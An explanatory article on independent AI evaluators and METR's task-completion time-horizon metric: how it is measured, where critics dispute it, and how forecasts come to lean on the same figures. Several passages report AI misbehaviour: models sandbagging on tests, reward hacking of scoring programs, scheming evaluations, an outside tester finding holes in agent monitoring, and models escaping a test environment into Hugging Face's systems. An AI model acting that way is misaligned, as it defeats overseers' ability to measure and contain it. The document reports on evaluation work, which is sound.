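# Reliance on a few independent evaluators to settle claims about AI capability

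## The outside evaluators and the claims they are asked to settle

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, release new models every few months and publish statements about what each can do. Investors, legislators and forecasters act on those statements, but very few of them can check whether they are true. That work falls largely to third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test AI systems or review a developer's evidence, and that no developer owns or governs. They include nonprofits, small companies and government bodies. There are not many of them, and the same few inform forecasts of AI progress, company safety policies and new laws.

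### Capability claims

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, under stated conditions and to a stated level of reliability. The conditions cause most of the difficulty. Suppose a company says its model can do four hours of a programmer's work. Nobody can test that claim until someone specifies whether the model must succeed half the time or nine times in ten, whether it can search the web, and how many tries it gets. Two honest testers who specify these differently will report different results for the same model.

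A developer knows its own model better than outsiders do, so its claims about the model deserve some weight. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons why those claims are not enough. Developers cannot foresee everything outsiders will do with a system, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Developers also want to launch, and a safety team may be pressured to narrow its tests or sign off early to meet a release date. Outsiders cannot see whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The user guide to Evaluation Cards, a public catalogue of AI test results, describes a company's score on a safety test as "a claim, not an audited fact".

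In March 2026, Anthropic let one staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spend three weeks attacking part of the monitoring it uses to catch misbehavior by its internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. This was a test of a safeguard rather than a capability, but companies often rely on such safeguards when they argue that a very capable model is safe to use. One person's test of part of one system cannot establish how often such gaps occur, but it does show that a company with strong reasons to want its monitoring to work can still miss vulnerabilities that an outsider finds in weeks.

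### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The score depends on the model, but also on elicitation and the harness. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools and computing budget. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and control loops during a test. Both mattered less in the past, when, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply prompted them as a user would. A model that works for hours on a codebase needs a harness, and a bad one will lower its score.

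The resulting errors mostly lead to underestimates of what a model can do. A genuine success shows that the model can do at least this much under these conditions, but a failure may mean only that the tester gave up too soon or that the model declined to help. To avoid such refusals, OpenAI gave some outside testers versions of its models without the usual safety restrictions, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It also let several organisations read the models' written reasoning, where they could look for sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

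Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them or bounds their ability. A high score then still shows that a model can do the tasks, but not how much more it could do, so somebody has to build a harder test.

Much of this evidence reaches the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests of its abilities and risks. The developer writes the card, including any account of outside testing. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that cards varied widely. Some mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, many omitted details of method, and some companies did not name the evaluators they had used.

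### Who the evaluators are

Ten organisations account for much of what outsiders know, or think they know, about the abilities of leading models.

| Organisation | Main work | Best known for |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Testing dangerous or autonomous abilities | The time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model is estimated to complete half the time |
| Apollo Research | Testing dangerous or autonomous abilities | Tests for scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers in pursuit of some other aim |
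| SecureBio | Testing dangerous or autonomous abilities | The Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory problems |
| Transluce | Testing dangerous or autonomous abilities | Tools that search for unexpected model behaviour and help to explain it |
| Epoch AI | Keeping benchmarks and tracking progress | Databases of models and computing power, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems |
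| ARC Prize | Keeping benchmarks and tracking progress | ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests designed to be easy for people and hard for machines |
| Artificial Analysis | Keeping benchmarks and tracking progress | Side-by-side comparisons of models' quality, speed and price |
| Arena | Keeping benchmarks and tracking progress | Rankings from users' votes between two anonymous answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testing | One of the largest teams that test models for risks |
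| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government testing | Pre-release tests for the US government, and public assessments of Chinese models |

METR and the others in its group look for abilities that could do harm, so they often need access to a model before its release. The benchmark keepers can do much of their work with products that any customer can buy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that parts of the evaluation system, including coding and mathematics tests, grew out of efforts to market new models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi of a "performance-only view of the world" in which many evaluations never measure how often a model writes vulnerable software or how much its answers vary from one prompt to the next.

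The two government institutes have changed their names but still evaluate AI models. The British institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. CAISI took over from the US AI Safety Institute, which came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, as Christina Knight explained in an interview with Lawfare. Both have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch.

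Many firms, including Booz Allen, will test an AI system for a paying client, but far fewer examine unreleased models at leading companies. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few get earlier or deeper access. In autumn 2026, for example, two of the world's largest developers chose six organisations between them, and both chose METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

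### A count of the field

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, provides the fullest count so far. The researchers took 75 public system cards for frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, and traced every evaluation cited in them to the organisation behind it and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations they found, 68% were internal to the developers, which leaves about 166 from everyone else, or a little over two per card. The researchers call this outside layer thin, and they found that the same evaluators recur across developers. In some cases a developer had helped to fund the evaluators whose work appeared in the cards.

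The evaluators' funding also comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. A network this small would show some concentration by chance, so the researchers compared it with random pairings of funders and evaluators and found that the real network was significantly more concentrated. Because the field relies on few evaluators and few funders, a systematic mistake by one much-used evaluator could affect several developers' cards at once, and if one large funder withdrew, several evaluators could be affected.

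The researchers acknowledge that the study's main limit is that they could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Evaluators left unnamed in system cards would make outside evaluation look less extensive than it is, while undisclosed payments from developers would make it look more independent than it is. The count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a three-week investigation, so the 68% is a share of the evaluations in system cards, not the share of a release decision that rested on the company's own work. System cards also would not usually include what trackers such as Epoch AI or Arena publish about a model in the months after its launch.

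### From pilots in 2023 to pledges in 2026

OpenAI says it began giving outsiders early versions of its models with GPT-4, released in March 2023. One of the first groups to test GPT-4 was a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. That team later became METR. No law required the testing, and no standard specified how to do it. The British institute started work in November 2023, and its American counterpart followed.

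By 2025, outside tests had become a regular part of large launches. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of long-running autonomous work, scheming, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking, among other things. But the form of the tests had not changed much. Brundage and colleagues describe those at the end of that year as one-off snapshots, done under confidential contracts that each company wrote from scratch, with little attention to how the company managed risk. Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched an institute called AVERI to press for proper audits, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts. Testing still depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) appeared in July.

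By then evaluators had begun to work inside the companies. METR was the first to do so, spending three weeks at Anthropic in March. The second engagement followed an accident in which OpenAI models under internal test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated in July and August, spending six days on site at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators were hampered because they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and because the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

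On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower development of AI capabilities. Its first step was a unilateral commitment by Anthropic to host embedded evaluators, which are outside evaluators whose staff work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and people. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported that the arrangement would be permanent and that Anthropic would have no editorial control over what the evaluators published. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. Within a week, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also cited supportive statements from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.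 Several signatories work for evaluators and so had an interest in the outcome, though most of the conditions the letter proposes would bind the companies.

The pledges have had uneven results. Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access in October. OpenAI's four agreements came in November, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of partners but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge.

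### Measuring, judging and deciding

It is easy to talk as if an evaluator passes or fails a model. That runs together three jobs, which different people usually do.

Measuring means running a test and reporting the result, such as METR's time horizon or a score on SecureBio's virology test. A measurement doesn't have to come from a benchmark. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refused nothing, and to score how much its guidance would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. Measuring doesn't settle whether a result is acceptable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the paper behind the catalogue of test results, deliberately leaves that question out because the answer varies with the jurisdiction and the use.

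Judging means reading a company's argument and saying whether the evidence supports it. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it had to ask whether a malicious user could make it dangerous in biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment to test that at full scale, so OpenAI ran the worst-case retraining itself. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining its methods and results but ran no experiment of their own. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. METR did the same kind of work when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits of a frontier developer, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Reviewers who do this work depend heavily on what the company chooses to give them.

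So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to bring in an outside evaluator and whether to release, delay or restrict a model after the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provide for external evaluation "as appropriate". OpenAI's policy provides for it only if the company judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, gave OpenAI 25% for third-party replication of its evaluations because of these conditions.

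*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum essay, argues that evaluators let companies carry on until a third party proves that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that it is safe. The essay quotes the UK institute's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety", which is a fair warning against treating a clean test result as proof that a system is safe. But whoever writes the rules for release decides who bears the burden of proof, and a legislature that put it on developers would still need somebody to do the measuring.

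## How METR's time horizon is measured

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measurement that outsiders make of AI systems. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to tell from ordinary benchmark scores what a model can do in the real world. A score of 60% means little to someone who has not seen the questions, but almost anyone can understand a claim that a model succeeds half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person five hours. To produce such a claim, METR's staff have to choose tasks, time people on them, run the model and fit a curve, and every step involves judgement.

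METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work unattended. Models typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, whose problems mostly involve making a machine-learning system run better. The longest tasks take a person 20 to 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or fail.

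A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow tester. If one person succeeds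 in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. In a METR note on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that switching to the ordinary average has an effect of about 25% across the suite.

For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human completion time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that four in five individual completion times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that four in five expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at eight hours based on an expert's estimate could therefore plausibly take two.

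### Running the model

Testers first try a new model on a small practice set of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as incorrectly formatted commands. They then run the model on the main set, typically six or eight times per task, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

METR checks the automatic scores because models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The reviewers must decide whether each run used a clever shortcut or cheated, and the more runs they count as cheating, the shorter the model's measured time horizon.

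The harness and the software that runs the tests also affect the measured horizon. In January 2026 METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. METR ran the same tasks in both. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Much of the difference is due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did pass significantly more often in Vivaria, which suggests that its harness happened to suit them better.

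### Fitting the curve

After all the runs, METR has a pass rate for each task and a human time for each task. It fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S and describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

success probability = logistic(b × (log2 h − log2 t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the function gives 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from five hours to ten. METR fits h and b by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely.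 It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one problem do not dominate the result.

Here is an illustrative example, with numbers that belong to no real model. Suppose the fit gives h = 8 hours and b = 0.6. The predicted success rates are then:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
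| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the left side of the formula equals 0.8. The part inside the logistic function must then equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be shorter than eight hours by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5, which makes the 80% horizon about 1.6 hours. A second model with the same eight-hour 50% horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 3.6 hours, so two models that look identical on the usual graph can differ a good deal in reliability.

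The same formula puts the first model's 99% horizon at under two and a half minutes, but that figure is unreliable. The limitations note estimates that measuring 99% reliability would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, and almost no marking errors. METR has only 228 tasks in total, so it publishes only the 50% and 80% horizons.

Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

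METR's estimates also depend on the shape of the curve it chose. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can account for those failures only by becoming flatter, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. In its study of modelling assumptions, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Other reasonable curves changed the same model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

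METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR draws random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data, refits the curve to each sample, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in which tasks are in the suite, but not error in the human completion times.

### The January 2026 revision

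By the end of 2025 the best models were passing so many of the longer tasks that little remained to constrain the upper end of the curve. METR responded with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
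| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Upper confidence bound for Opus 4.5, relative to the estimate | 4.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The narrower confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was a real improvement that came from more than doubling the number of long tasks. But the number of long tasks with a measured human time fell by one, so nearly all the added precision at the long end depends on estimates of how long people would take. The confidence interval does not account for error in those estimates.

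The revision also made progress appear faster, cutting the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from five and a half months to a little over four, although the models had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that the two suites measure slightly different trends. It considers the new suite better overall.

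The gain in precision did not last long. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after joining METR, Cotra (2026) declines to take the 12-hour figure literally because the interval is so wide. The estimate also depended heavily on a handful of tasks. METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of its 228 tasks, and without those 34 the model's horizon drops to a little over seven hours, mostly because it did so well on the five from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

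### The November 2026 update

METR's next update therefore needed harder tasks, which would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models were still improving exponentially on work that a program can check, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

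The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. In the January data, it was about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, a 196-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by less than four, while an 89-day doubling time multiplies it by about 17, so a doubling time should be quoted with the period it covers. Horizons in hours need similar care. The November results and the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 are not directly comparable, because one was measured on the old tasks and the other on the new ones.

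The update also tested models on work that no program can grade, which the original suite had excluded. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade them. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish, so for now the exponential trend describes the work that is easiest to check.

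### What critics dispute

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the time-horizon graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, an inference METR also rejects. Most of the argument is about how far the result generalizes beyond the tasks used to measure it.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear goals and answers that a program can mark. The people who set the human times also start each task without knowing the project, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project would often need less time. METR's original paper found that models did worse on messier tasks, and its follow-up work found that their results dropped substantially when graders judged the whole piece of work instead of only whether it passed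 the automatic test. Better task design may not fix another problem, which is that developers train models on large numbers of problems that a computer can mark, so any automatically marked test resembles the training. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic problems than the companies do, and the limitations note acknowledges that this is hard.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared published horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how their models perform at the companies' own work. He found that at 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Those METR-style horizons were not measured by METR but extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so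 some of the gap may come from the conversion. There is little doubt that the internal horizons are shorter, though, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on jobs its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

METR usually argues in its defence that the trend matters more than the level. If real work were always thirty times harder than the test, the horizon on real work would be much shorter but would double just as often, so forecasts would be late by a fixed amount. A factor of 32 is five doublings, which take about 1.8 years at 131 days each, METR's January figure for models since 2023. Naam's more damaging finding is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the trend on METR's tasks will not carry over to real work either, but four months of data from one company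 is too little to establish this.

Critics also doubt the human times. Four attempts per task is a small sample, and the people making them differ in skill and presumably in effort. METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would be faster than its testers. Using their times would shorten the measured task lengths and therefore the horizons. METR also leaves out failed attempts. When someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take longer than that, but the person may also have quit for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, which METR says happened often. Counting the failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis in which the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

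METR again bases its reply on the trend. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and METR argues in its limitations note that over so wide a range, even an error that grows with task length would hardly change the doubling time.

METR most often had to estimate how long a task takes people, rather than measure it, when the task was long. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Resolving this would require more timed attempts by people at long tasks.

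The third complaint is that the suite covers little besides software. METR applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models saw the screen poorly. In some fields the method hardly works, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. METR found only a weak link between the two for questions about videos. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark that attaches a payment to each programming task, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's success. The limitations note says the reason is still unclear. Even within METR's suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship between human time and difficulty for models was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

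The limitations note also gives warnings that critics raise less often. Some work is worth handing to a machine only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 50% horizon of several hours does not mean that anyone can delegate several hours of work. Small differences between models mean little, and the author sees no point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. Horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret, because most human projects of that length involve other people and the suite has no task in which a model works with anyone. The author still defends the long-run trend on software and research tasks, which the note put at one doubling every six to seven months. METR's own figures show faster doubling for models since 2023, so the trend is still evidence of rapid growth but not of a fixed rate.

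### Why almost nobody else produces the figure

METR has published its analysis code and results, so anyone who knows some statistics can refit the curve, but repeating the measurement is much harder.

The largest obstacle is the cost of human time, which rises as models become more capable. The forum essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. These figures assume that everyone succeeds. Each failure would mean paying for another attempt or relying on an estimate.

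Other evaluators also could not borrow most of METR's tasks. METR keeps about 85% of them private, because a developer that trained on them, even by accident, would spoil the test. For the same reason, when METR tests a model with downloadable weights, it has to find a hosting company that will keep no record of the tasks. This secrecy also prevents others from checking the measurement from start to finish.

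Early access to models also matters, because an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and longer if the testing software breaks or a task needs repair. An evaluator with access before release can have a figure ready near launch day, while anyone else has to wait until the model is on sale to start. Even METR does not evaluate every important model.

Having a language model guess how long people would need costs less than timing them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* does this for a separate set of machine-learning tasks. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's figure, but finds a doubling time of 4.8 months since 2023, close to the 4.3 months in METR's January revision. Because the tasks differ, the gap in hours does not show that the guesses are wrong, but nobody can check them without human times for the same tasks.

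## How forecasts and public debate come to depend on the same figures

People who want a time horizon for a forecast or an article mostly use METR's, since almost nobody else produces one. They republish it in charts, models and news stories, often adding their own calculations. A reader who sees the same rate of progress in several places can easily mistake the repetition for independent findings.

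### How one measurement becomes several sources

METR first publishes its estimates on its own results page. Epoch AI republishes them in *METR Time Horizons* and says it takes the numbers "directly from METR's own analysis", so its chart can't independently confirm them. Epoch AI also introduces the figure as the longest task a model can complete, although its methodology notes correctly describe it as the 50% point on a fitted curve.

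For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, fitted its own trend lines to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also gave the gap as a ratio of task lengths, 1.74, which is the same estimate in another form. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, and 2^0.8 is 1.74. Tom's Hardware then ran the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The four-month figure has some separate support, because Epoch AI got a similar average from its Capabilities Index.

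In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis to calculate how far models were behind the closed frontier. He measured each lag by how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Both lags could change without any change in the models if Artificial Analysis weighted its tests differently.

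News stories tend to simplify the figure. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting twice as good every seven months, but the doubling was in the length of software tasks AI could complete. In November, Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, gave the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at about seven months since 2019. Four months is closer to the January 2026 figure for models since 2023. Much of the difference comes from measuring from 2023 instead of 2019, but someone who read both stories might conclude that progress had sped up enormously in nine months.

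Readers can also easily miss how uncertain the figures are. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that readers of METR's page had to hover over the dot for Claude Opus 4.6 to see how wide its interval was. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A screenshot of the graph may not show the interval.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The clearest case of a forecast using an evaluator's figure comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Transformer reported that the group once called METR's measure the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

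The group's original model forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group related METR's horizons to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. They then chose a horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, worked out the effective compute required to reach it, and estimated when a company would have that much.

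In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because of newly measured models and the switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1. That revision had made the trend steeper without any change in the models, so part of the shift in his forecast probably reflects METR's choice of tasks.

By August the group had become less comfortable with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two "huge weaknesses": nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about whether each doubling gets easier than the last. When one reader set the December 2025 version of the model to assume that doublings get no easier, it projected no Automated Coder until 2042.

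They therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates company revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version, Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and set the threshold for the Automated Coder at 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That points to spring 2028.

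This method also draws on METR, since Kokotajlo took 1.04 from its study of programmers as roughly the lowest plausible uplift and weighed it against an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. The AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views.

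### The November 2026 forecast

The current forecast depends on a different METR figure. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured this with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which yearly gains had risen from about 15 points to 29. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

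METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of the group's models.

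The forecasters then ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028. The forecasters all now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they call the METR report their biggest source of evidence.

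Much of the forecasters' other evidence also came from Anthropic, including staff estimates of their own productivity and a graph of how many research tasks AI had taken over. If Anthropic's experience is unusual, several of the methods will be wrong at once. The forecasters also could not examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it.

Within a week, the number spread through commentary, a forecast and news coverage that all depend on one investigation of one company. On 6 November Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but had neither contributed to the report nor seen the unredacted version. Three days later Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report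 had "updated many towards shorter timelines" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The AI Futures Project published its forecast on 10 November. By 12 November it had reached Chinese readers through 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a news article reporting that Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now thought superhuman AI researchers might arrive the following year.

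Each writer also adds assumptions. Cotra reasons that if capabilities are improving twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labor matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate, but the squaring magnifies any error in the figure for algorithms.

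Agreement between forecasting models can be misleading for a similar reason. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of METR's researchers had published a timelines model, a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Agreement between these two models would be a weak check on either.

### How much an error would move the date

The simplest forecast from a time horizon needs only a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time:

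months to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ starting horizon)

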